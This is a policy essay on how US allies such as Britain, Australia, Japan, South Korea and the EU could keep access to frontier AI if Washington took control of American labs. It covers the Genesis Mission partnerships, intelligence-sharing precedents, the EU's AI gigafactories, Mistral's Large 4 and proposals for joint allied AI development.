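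According to Sofi, a model that interprets sonar and recommends when to fire a weapon needs training on a scale that few computing centers can manage. The Energy Department has several of these centers, but AUKUS connects defense ministries, so it had no route into that department. The executive order gave American companies detailed terms for using the department's computers, but directed officials only to explore international collaboration "to the extent appropriate." Sofi reports that the first 24 partner organizations, which the department announced in December 2025, were all American.

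The allies' alternatives all had drawbacks. Britain was planning a comparable supercomputer for 2027, at great expense. Australia was building a Top Secret cloud with Amazon, also due in 2027, but would need to negotiate security terms for each program. Sofi proposed letting AUKUS governments use the same kind of research agreement that Genesis offers to companies. Agreed defense priorities would be approved in advance, officials would review exploratory work case by case, and Congress would be told about large allocations of computing time. Australia would keep control of any model trained on its submarine data, with technical safeguards to stop the United States from using it unilaterally.

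Three months later, Washington admitted Japan, an ally that belongs to neither AUKUS nor Five Eyes. Under the agreement described in the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, if its legislature approves the money. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and advanced materials, with access to the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. The president of RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, welcomed Japan's selection as the first international partner (Gonokami, 2026, *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership*).

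The US-Japan agreement is for scientific research, and time on a government supercomputer does not include the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest model. Within that scope, the terms look generous. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) reports that each country's researchers can receive the same permissions as the other's, although the two governments were still discussing how to handle important data. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, expected to announce more countries later in the year and said they would be strong allies with democratic values.

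Foreign companies are also partners. An undated Department of Energy list of more than 60 partner organizations includes Nokia of Finland, Siemens of Germany and the British software company AVEVA, perhaps through their American operations. It does not include Anthropic, which Sofi had named among the original partners.

Britain's publicly announced cooperation is narrower than Japan's. In September, its atomic energy authority and an Energy Department laboratory in Princeton signed a declaration to explore linking two supercomputers for fusion research. The British machine has £45 million of government funding and the American one cost $13 million, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026). Both sides would train the same AI models on data from two similar fusion experiments. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion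 strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) presents the agreement as a fusion project and does not mention Genesis.

Britain also has a broader memorandum with Washington from September 2025. It proposes joint research with the Energy Department and shared allocations of computing time, but Verdict notes that either side can end it by written notice. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had paused work under it because of trade disagreements.

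Sofi's complaint that Genesis admitted only Americans is out of date, but the complaint about AUKUS largely stands. Australia, whose needs prompted the article, has no known agreement like Japan's. The argument that Genesis lay outside defense has also weakened. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies were contributing, according to the White House, and the Aerospace Corporation's *NASA, DOD and Others Join Energy Department-Led Genesis Mission* (2026) named the Defense Department among the new participants. AUKUS might therefore gain access through a department it already works with, but security officials are also more likely to want a say over which foreigners may use the machines.

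### The pause in intelligence for Ukraine

The United States can stop sharing intelligence abruptly, as it did with Ukraine in March 2025. On February 28, President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of reporters in the Oval Office. Within days, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, and on March 5 CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. American officials said they wanted Zelensky to commit to peace talks. They ended both suspensions on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

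Accounts of the pause disagree about how much intelligence stopped and how much that hurt Ukraine. Ukraine lost ground in Russia's Kursk region that week, but its forces there were already in trouble. Washington withheld the intelligence to change Ukraine's policy, and nobody suggested that it had become unsafe to share. The motive is less clear in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which ended after the company fixed a security problem.

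The pause also affected partners that were still willing to help Ukraine. British newspapers reported that Washington had told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. Washington could do this because the country that originates intelligence controls whether recipients may share it further. Britain could still send its own intelligence, and France said it would continue to send its own. An ally that wanted to share an American model's findings with a third country would face the same restriction.

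Ukraine lost access to a commercial product as well. Maxar, an American satellite company, said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a program that distributed images the government had bought. The suspension did not cover Maxar's separate contracts with other governments. This is a reason for an AI customer to sign its own contract with a lab instead of relying on an American government account. That reason would be much weaker after a takeover, because the government would control both kinds of access.

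Ukraine is an imperfect comparison for Britain or Australia because it had no alliance treaty with the United States and depended on American intelligence far more than the United States depended on Ukraine's. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a ground station for American spy satellites that would be very hard to replace, and Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, supplies the NSA with intelligence every day. Cutting them off completely would hurt American agencies too. But the United States could withhold a new model while leaving the rest of the relationship alone, much as it for decades limited the intelligence it shared with New Zealand.

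### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the US government had to decide which allies to tell. This should have been an easy case for Five Eyes, which began as a codebreaking partnership.

On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint public statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of that newer cryptography, and at first it was unclear whether the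 agencies' statement referred to the same work.

Britain cleared up the confusion on Thursday. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA." That reply fits the rule that the originator decides what a partner may disclose.

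The date Britain found out is not public. By Thursday, the NCSC was ready to brief journalists and vouch for the discovery, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office had endorsed the American assessment (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026). The NCSC also published advice, *Cryptographic agility* (2026), which warned that cryptography was developing faster than usual. Officials could have prepared all this overnight, but it seems more likely that Britain knew before the public announcement, perhaps by a few days or by several weeks. It is also not public when Canada, Australia and New Zealand were told, or whether Japan, South Korea and EU governments received anything beyond the public statement.

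The NSA urged immediate acceleration, but Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum protection by the end of 2030. Whitehouse insisted that the deadline was not optional. About 70 percent of Britain's internet traffic already had this protection, which may help explain why the NCSC saw no need to bring the date forward.

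Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased and that the companies will not publish their methods. No public information indicates that British officials could use the models. Without them, the NCSC could act on the weaknesses that the NSA described, but could not check which other systems the same models might break. This limitation will matter more if the companies make further discoveries. Axios said the NSA's oversight of unreleased models functions like "a secret regulatory regime," according to Constantin in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026).

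On balance, this episode counts in favor of Five Eyes as a channel for sharing findings. The United States told Britain something extremely sensitive, and Britain could reassure its public within a day. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover. The companies had already disclosed the weaknesses to the government and planned to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, so officials knew that word might get out. If the government owned the only lab that knew about a weakness, it could keep it secret for longer while the NSA exploited it.

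GCHQ and the NSA have kept a cryptographic discovery to themselves before. In the early 1970s, GCHQ mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. GCHQ told the NSA but did not tell the public until 1997. Banks and software companies benefited from the idea before then only because US university researchers independently discovered and published it.

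### What these channels could carry after a takeover

Cleared officials using models on classified networks would be the easiest users to accommodate. The five governments already share such networks, and Australia's Top Secret cloud would be an obvious place to run a state-controlled model. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so an American government laboratory has already dealt with many of the practical problems. A takeover might even simplify the negotiations, because the Australian government would deal with one American agency instead of asking that agency for permission and a company for a contract.

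Security clearances would slow AI sharing. Sofi notes that the United States and Australia do not recognize each other's clearances, so researchers are vetted twice, and those with family or educational ties to certain countries can wait longer. A new model might be out of date by the time a large team had permission to use it.

Warnings would be easier to share, because a few officials can receive one and decide whom to tell. An agency can also write a less secret version for wider use that leaves out how it learned of the danger. The public statements about cryptography worked roughly this way. A hospital could learn from them that it should update its systems, but not which algorithm was weak. That is enough when a routine software update fixes the problem, but less helpful for an engineer deciding which old equipment to replace first.

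The NCSC could also use a model on behalf of organizations that weren't allowed to use it themselves. A hospital could submit its software, and cleared staff could use the model to find flaws and send back fixes. This would need many staff, and the hospital would have to show its code to an intelligence agency and possibly to the Americans running the model. It would probably be worth doing for power grids and payment systems, but it could not cover every business in the country.

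Most people use frontier models for work that doesn't involve classified information. A doctor summarizing patient records or a bank checking loan documents needs a reliable service all day, and neither could use one that required a security clearance. If Britain arranged access for 100,000 officials, that would cover about one resident in 700, and everyone else would still depend on whatever the state-controlled labs sold commercially. Intelligence-sharing channels also seem poorly suited to commercial access because the 1946 agreement restricted commercial use to keep private firms from profiting from shared intelligence.

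Britain and Australia could therefore keep fairly good access for defense while the rest of their economies lost it. Their governments might complain less, because their officials with the most influence in Washington would still have the models they needed. In June 2026, by contrast, British ministers and businesses lost access together and wanted the same thing.

Japan, South Korea and most EU countries would have to use other routes. All cooperate with the United States on intelligence to some extent, but Washington sets the terms country by country. Japan takes part in Genesis, while South Korea has smaller agreements between laboratories. R&D World reports that South Korea's energy research institute signed memorandums with two Energy Department laboratories and discussed joint projects connected with Genesis. These arrangements could give scientists access to computing power and perhaps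 to specialized models, but they offer little to cyber defenders in either country.

Germany's XKeyscore deal is probably the better guide for European security agencies. They could offer data, listening sites or expertise in return for limited use of a model. Smaller EU countries have less to offer. A German agency that the US allowed to use a model would still need American permission to share its findings with the Czechs.

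## Europe's effort to build its own models and computing centers

No EU country belongs to Five Eyes or AUKUS, so those channels would give the EU little if Washington took over the labs. The EU's main alternative is to act now to reduce the loss if American access is cut later. The French company Mistral has released a large open-weight model, and the EU is promising money for very large data centers, though none of these existed as of December 2026. Both the model and the planned data centers depend on American chips.

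### The gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven "AI gigafactories," data centers big enough to train frontier models. Four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and three larger ones at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips. The EU already supports 19 smaller centers, which it calls AI factories. The call has room for only three of the larger sites, but Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) reported that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain all backed plans for sites of that size.

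The EU's AI gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion, with €20 billion from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and its member states. The winning companies pay for construction. Instead of giving them grants, governments commit in advance to buying computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's commitment at each site cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match it. So far the EU has committed €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027, which member states have not yet agreed on.

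Companies originally had until November 12 to bid for the AI gigafactories, but in October, with no bids in, the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline doesn't prove much, since bidders for large contracts usually submit late. The next delay is more worrying. On November 5, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, extended the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, because some governments had not yet committed their own money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

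At least one serious group has formed to bid for an AI gigafactory. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton would spread theirs across Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose (Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

EuroHPC JU expected to name the winners of its AI gigafactory call in early 2027 and have their sites operating within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first site is therefore unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. On November 30, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). On the official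 schedule, that period will end before any gigafactory opens.

Europeans may not be the main users of the sites, at least at first. The tender lets the big American cloud companies act as anchor customers, which commit early to a large share of a site, and exempts the services they run there from some of its sovereignty conditions. Bidders that rely on a few such customers must explain how they will find others over time. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, had warned the tender's organizers of this risk in March in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

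The rule makes sense because a data center without customers goes bankrupt, and European demand may not fill seven of these. Its effect in a takeover would depend on who owns the chips. If Microsoft only rents them and Washington orders it to leave, the European operator could give the capacity to someone else. If Microsoft brings its own, the operator would be left with a building and a good power connection but no chips. The governments buying computing time could ask for the right to take over an anchor customer's capacity in an emergency, which might be worth more to them than a lower price.

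### One European site and one American site

Suppose one of the three largest gigafactories installs exactly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72, the figure used above for Abu Dhabi, they would draw

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{chips}}{72\ \text{chips per rack}} \times 140\ \text{kW per rack} \approx 194{,}000\ \text{kW}$$

or 194 megawatts. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the site's power, the total would be about 243 megawatts. One of the EU's largest planned sites would thus be about as big as the first phase of Stargate UAE.

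OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is much bigger. Its developer, Crusoe, designed it for 1.2 gigawatts and planned to finish it in mid-2026. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would equip it with about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300. On those plans, Abilene would have four times as many chips as the gigafactory and about five times the power, and would be finished about two years earlier. All seven gigafactories together, at their minimum sizes, would have one and a half times as many chips as Abilene.

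The comparison is slightly unfair to Europe, because 100,000 chips is a minimum and a site equipped in 2028 would have faster ones. But American companies will buy the faster chips too.

### Fifteen percent of the world's compute

Snabe's blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. The Commission has said only that it will review the recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had set the same target in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, 2026).

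Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's present share at around 5 percent and its AI data centers at 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It also uses a projection of 300 gigawatts worldwide in 2030. The target of 15 percent would then be 45 gigawatts, about 20 times the 2026 figure. The seven gigafactories, at their minimum sizes, would need about 1.5 gigawatts including overhead, or 3 percent of the target. Private companies would have to build nearly all the rest.

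Europe is already building a good deal of computing capacity. If most announced projects go ahead, it will have over 17 gigawatts by 2031, according to the forecast. Its share of global capacity would still be slightly below 5 percent, because other regions are growing as fast.

The target is also flawed because it counts computing capacity in Europe regardless of who controls it. Europe 2031's route to 15 percent relies partly on American AI companies investing more in Europe. A gigawatt that Microsoft owned in Portugal would count toward the target, but a US government in control of Microsoft would decide what ran on it. Europe 2031 argues that compute on European soil is itself a deterrent, since anyone would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosted half the world's supply. That may be true at half, but at 15 percent the deterrent is weaker, and it works only if Washington believes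 that European governments would seize the machines. A more useful target would count the compute that European operators could keep running against Washington's wishes.

### Mistral's Large 4

In October 2026, Mistral released Large 4, its largest model, which has about a trillion parameters. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the number of chips as 3,800. The company's Paris campus is one of the largest AI data centers in the EU (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Still, Mistral trained Large 4 on about 1 percent as many chips as are planned for Abilene.

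The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the preview version of Large 4 a score of 38 on its index of general ability. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that this made Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but that open-weight models from four Chinese companies (Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) scored higher. In November, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the index. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American leaders, so the best European one is even further behind.

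Large 4's best result in the independent tests was in cybersecurity, where a cutoff would hurt most. Mistral then trained it for three more weeks, which improved its coding and cyber-defense scores, before publishing the weights on October 29 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral says the model now leads other open-weight models in both fields. Maier, writing after the release, still judged it to be in the middle of the pack overall.

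Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. That worry is reasonable after the June order. Under the assumptions used for Abu Dhabi, a hospital group could run Large 4 on eight GB300s, and neither Washington nor Mistral could take the copy back. If all 600,000 gigafactory chips ran such a model and each copy handled 100 requests at a time, they could handle 7.5 million requests at once for the EU's population of about 450 million. That would supply public services and a large part of the economy with a decent model.

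But the model would become outdated, which would matter a great deal for defending the hospital's network, though little for summarizing patient records. Mistral has to keep training new models just to avoid falling further behind the Americans, and each will probably need more chips than the last.

The Commission wants a second source of European models. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to fund one project that will train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). One grant can start such a project, but it won't pay for later models.

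### Which dependence each step removes

| Step | What Europe could do without | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories with European owners and customers | American cloud companies | American chips, spare parts and chip software |
| Mistral's open weights | An American lab's consent to run a model | Chips to run it and to train its successors |
| Chinese open weights | An American lab's consent to run a model | Chips to run them, and Chinese companies willing to keep publishing |
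| More American data centers in Europe | Very little | American owners, chips and models |

Europe's models and computing centers all need advanced chips, and the Commission has planned on American supply. It signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that gigafactory builders can get hardware, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Those letters do not bind the US Commerce Department. If Commerce began to enforce its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips against friendly countries, Mistral could keep using the chips it had but would need American permission to buy the ones for its next model.

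The 2028 opening date is a bigger weakness than the size of the sites, because a chip already installed in Finland would be far more useful in a takeover than one still on order. For most of the next two years, Europe's largest public program will have, at most, chips on order.

Chinese models would close part of the gap immediately, because several are better than Large 4 and free to download. Relying on them is also safer than relying on hosted access to an American model, since China can't switch off a copy running on a European server. But if the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing weights, European users would be left with an aging model and no supplier to replace it. China has already applied similar pressure by limiting supplies of minerals that the tech industry needs. Security agencies also object that testing may not reveal a flaw that someone deliberately trained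 into a model. These risks matter little for uses such as a town council's translation service.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain has focused more on being useful to the American labs than on matching them. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, argue that the AI Security Institute's testing work gives the country privileged access to new models, which helps both its security and its economy. They also want the government to treat British technology companies as something to offer the United States and China in return for access. The government already supports some of these companies through a Sovereign AI Fund and ARIA, an agency for high-risk research. Cavanaugh and Singer name the AI hardware companies Fractile and OLIX among the promising ones.

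Britain would struggle to compete on data centers. Some projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection, industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America, and 80 percent of the country's working data-center capacity is in London.

The British approach is cheap, and the return of early testing in October 2026 suggests that it can work. But it depends on American labs wanting an outside opinion, and managers who answered to the US government might not want one. Foreign buyers could also acquire the companies, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014.

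South Korea is building its own models and has been much stricter than the EU about what counts as its own. In August 2025, its science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, and gave them chips, data and other support to build Korean models. The ministry drops the weaker teams in stages and wants the survivors to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver, the country's biggest internet company, had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and the ministry decided that its entry did not meet the requirement for independent development.

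A rule like that guards against relying on China without anyone noticing, though it may also rule out the best model. It does nothing about dependence on chips, which still come mostly from Nvidia. South Korea has an advantage in chips that Europe lacks, because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's AI chips need. A long dispute over chips would therefore hurt the United States within months.

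### Could an American lab move to Europe?

Europe could get a frontier lab more quickly by attracting an existing one. If a company expected Washington to take it over, it might want to leave, and a European government might offer it land, power and a friendlier legal system. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop the move without asking Congress.

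To escape American control, a lab would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. Shipping the chips abroad counts as an export, so the Commerce Department could forbid it. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a lab would need millions. The president could also declare an emergency, freeze the lab's assets and block its dealings with foreigners. Nearly every large bank does business in the United States and would have to obey, so the lab would struggle even to pay salaries. Redwood Research expects the government to treat a move to an ally much the same way, and notes that Washington has used sanctions to make European companies follow its policy on Iran.

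The argument about weights is weaker than the rest. The Commerce Department dropped its special classification for weights in November, and emergency economic powers do not cover informational materials, which Legion's lawsuit claimed include AI models. A lab might win that point in court, but it would still have no chips and no bank.

If Redwood Research is right, Washington can stop a lab from leaving the United States more easily than it can nationalize one, so labs would probably lose the chance to leave before a takeover began. A lab already under government control would have no reason to try to leave.

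These powers could stop companies from leaving, but the essay concedes that they probably would not stop individuals from emigrating with their own savings. It doubts that what those people remember would be enough to compete with the labs they left. Mistral is a fair test of that doubt. Its three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and within four years they had built the best model outside the two leading countries, though it is still well short of the frontier. A takeover might push more researchers to leave, especially foreigners whom clearance rules exclude from the best projects. A government that wanted to hire them would need to have chips ready for them.

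### Are national AI programs a waste?

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) makes the broadest case against programs like these. Frazier distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which a country supplies all of its own data, compute, talent and energy, from a weak form in which trusted allies control some of them. If many countries pursue the strong form, Frazier argues, research will stop crossing borders and slow down. Defense agencies will dominate the spending because they can best justify it, so health and climate projects will lose out. Each country's precautions will also alarm the others and lead to the arms race they all feared.

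The gigafactories do not fit this description well. They are civilian, will sell computing time to companies and researchers across the EU, and will run on American chips, which makes them a case of weak sovereignty. Frazier proposed two remedies. The more feasible was for each country to endow institutions that develop AI for public purposes such as health care. The more ambitious was a set of agreements under which countries share AI technology unless they can justify withholding it. The June 2026 order has since shown what it is like to depend on a partner that does not feel obliged to justify its decisions.

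Waste is a more serious worry. Some 46 countries are paying for sovereign AI projects, and if each trains its own general-purpose model, most will spend a lot on models worse than those they could download for free. Open Future raises a related concern that by building gigafactories so far ahead of demand, the EU is betting that European AI will develop in a way that needs enormous computing centers. Mistral's example gives reason to doubt that bet, since Europe's leading lab trained its best model on a cluster that would take up 4 percent of one large gigafactory. Running models for millions of users could fill the rest, but only if those users don't prefer American models on American machines.

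The best reply is to treat the spending as insurance, which can be worthwhile even if Europe never catches up. The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year. Suppose a long cutoff of American AI would cost 1 percent of that, or €180 billion, and the gigafactories could prevent a third of the loss, or €60 billion. The €10 billion of public money would then be worth spending if the chance of such a cutoff during the sites' lifetime were more than one in six. The real threshold is lower, because governments get computing time for their money even without a cutoff. The 1 percent and one-third figures are invented, and a three-week cutoff like the one in June would cause a far smaller loss.

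The insurance argument justifies machines that run models more strongly than machines that train them. To get through a cutoff, a country needs chips on its own territory, staff who can operate them, and an open-weight model that it has already tested. Training a new frontier model costs much more and adds little protection in the first year, but it begins to matter after that, as the old model becomes outdated.

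Training its own models also helps a government in negotiations. If it has a tolerable model, it can refuse bad terms for a better one, and its engineers can judge whether the version on offer is the newest. Britain's nuclear history suggests this may be worth the expense, since Congress allowed weapon designs to be shared only with countries that had made substantial progress themselves.

Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies prefer what they call managed interdependence. They argue that no country, including the United States and China, can build every part of AI alone, so each should be self-reliant where that is feasible and useful, and manage its dependence elsewhere. This describes Europe's position well, but it is much less reassuring for a weaker party, because interdependence protects both sides only if each can hurt the other.

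### ASML and Europe's bargaining power

Europe can hurt the United States mainly through ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Chipmakers need these machines to make the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, these machines could in theory produce enough for another 780 to 870 gigawatts of compute from 2026 onward, or more than a gigawatt per machine. A single machine could thus print nearly all the chips for the seven gigafactories in about five years.

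Europe would find it hard to use ASML as leverage against the United States. Chipmakers already own hundreds of EUV machines, which would keep working if ASML stopped selling new ones. ASML could do damage sooner by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep the machines running, but that would first hurt TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Europe's AI chips as well as America's. The machines also contain American parts, including the light source, so Washington could retaliate by disrupting ASML's production.

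Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes a scenario in which the US government rations Europe's compute while both superpowers pressure Europe over ASML. This seems realistic, since the United States has already pressed the Netherlands for years to limit ASML's sales to China. Those limits may be Europe's most usable asset. In return for maintaining them, the Dutch government could seek concessions such as guaranteed chip deliveries to European-owned data centers. It could do so now, while Washington wants its cooperation and before anyone's supply has been cut off.

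The EU can also respond to economic pressure under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023, by restricting a country's trade, investment and services. With enough votes from member states, it could limit American technology companies' business in Europe, and the US government would bear part of the loss directly if it owned shares in them. But the law defines coercion as an attempt to make the EU or a member state change a policy, and the June order contained no demands on Europe. If a state-controlled lab withheld its best model from all foreigners for security reasons and made no demands, that would probably not count as coercion under the law, however much harm it did.

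## Proposals for allies to develop AI together

Europe's own programs would leave it with weaker models than America's, and most other allies have even less computing power. Several proposals would have allies pool their resources, with or without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together without the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in a public-private partnership. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, proposes spreading data centers among democracies under American leadership. Pax Silica, a US-led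 declaration on AI supply chains, already exists.

| | Oxford blueprint | Belfield's partnership | Compute coalition | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member governments, in money, chips, data or staff | Governments, technology companies and large investors | Mostly technology companies | Each government and company, for its own projects |
| Where the chips are | A few core sites in member countries | The United States | Across allied democracies | Wherever each project puts them |
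| Who holds the weights | The founders would decide | The partnership, perhaps with copies at licensed organizations abroad | The companies | The companies |
| Who decides | Appointed managers, under member governments | Washington, after consulting allies | Each country and company for itself | Each government for itself |
| What stops a shutout | Members' differing interests | Allies' threat to leave | Hosts' power over local data centers | Nothing binding |

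### Mid-sized countries without Washington

Abecassis and colleagues call their intended members "AI bridge powers," meaning countries that have researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can adopt American or Chinese models and risk a cutoff, or use them sparingly and fall behind. The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries that share the bill can each have a better model than they could afford alone. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

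Extrapolating from past trends, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster of chips would cost about $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are rough. They also cite data showing that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips, roughly 7 percent of the American total.

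They answer the cost objection by arguing that members need not match American spending. Members could bet on new algorithms and on reliability, which hospitals and banks value, and learn from DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less. Mistral's Large 4 has since supported only half of this argument, because it was cheap to train but trails the leaders by a wide margin. The authors add that the money would not be wasted if the partnership fell short, since members would still have data centers, datasets and trained staff.

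They count 87 of the world's 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as either coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California long ago, whom the partnership could try to recruit but who might not come.

The blueprint argues that members shouldn't simply rely on downloading open-weight models, because some licenses forbid military use, security agencies will probably stop companies from publishing the most capable models, and countries that always follow others in AI lose productivity. The second reason is weaker for now because Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models.

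To avoid slow joint decisions, member governments would oversee the project but leave daily control to appointed managers. Countries that contributed more might get broader licensing rights, a system adapted from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding a model, whereas a single government faces little resistance at home. This argument is stronger for outsiders than for members, because a country that hosted a core site could shut the other members out without anyone's agreement.

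The plan's biggest weakness is its dependence on American chips. Its notes acknowledge that computing power in practice means American-made chips, and that the plan assumes American companies will keep selling them. The US government could therefore stop the partnership from growing by blocking those sales, as it could with Mistral.

### Washington and its allies together

Belfield avoids the chip problem by putting the United States in charge. The other members would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. They would help pay for clusters that could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and contribute Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, French and Canadian electricity, and British and Canadian researchers.

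The partnership would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If that worked, members would decide every year or two whether to build a bigger cluster. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest processors only to the partnership, and the private labs would merge their frontier projects into it. Belfield considers outright nationalization very unlikely, partly because buying the companies would cost trillions. But the partnership would be a takeover as defined here, since the US government would have the final say.

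Belfield considers giving members a vote, whether by consensus, by majority or weighted by contribution, and concludes that Washington would not accept the risk of being deadlocked or outvoted. Allies would more likely be notified and consulted. The model is the F-35 fighter program, in which a country's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how early, while the United States gets first access. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns, which suggests that joint projects can be slow even when one member leads.

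The ability to leave a joint project protects an ally against being shut out. In theory, the allies could also start a rival project, since together they have the chip factories, researchers and power. Belfield calls this second best and doubts it is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defense against China. Without Taiwan, a rival project would struggle to get any advanced chips.

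American officials would probably object that allies leak. Klaus Fuchs, the spy who ended the talks with Britain in 1950, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that several other atomic spies were American, that the United States already shares closely guarded secrets with allies, and that American agencies would guard the clusters. The labs may be the greater risk. According to Belfield, none of them in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs. Reaching the level needed against hostile states would require intrusive vetting and windowless offices, and some researchers would quit.

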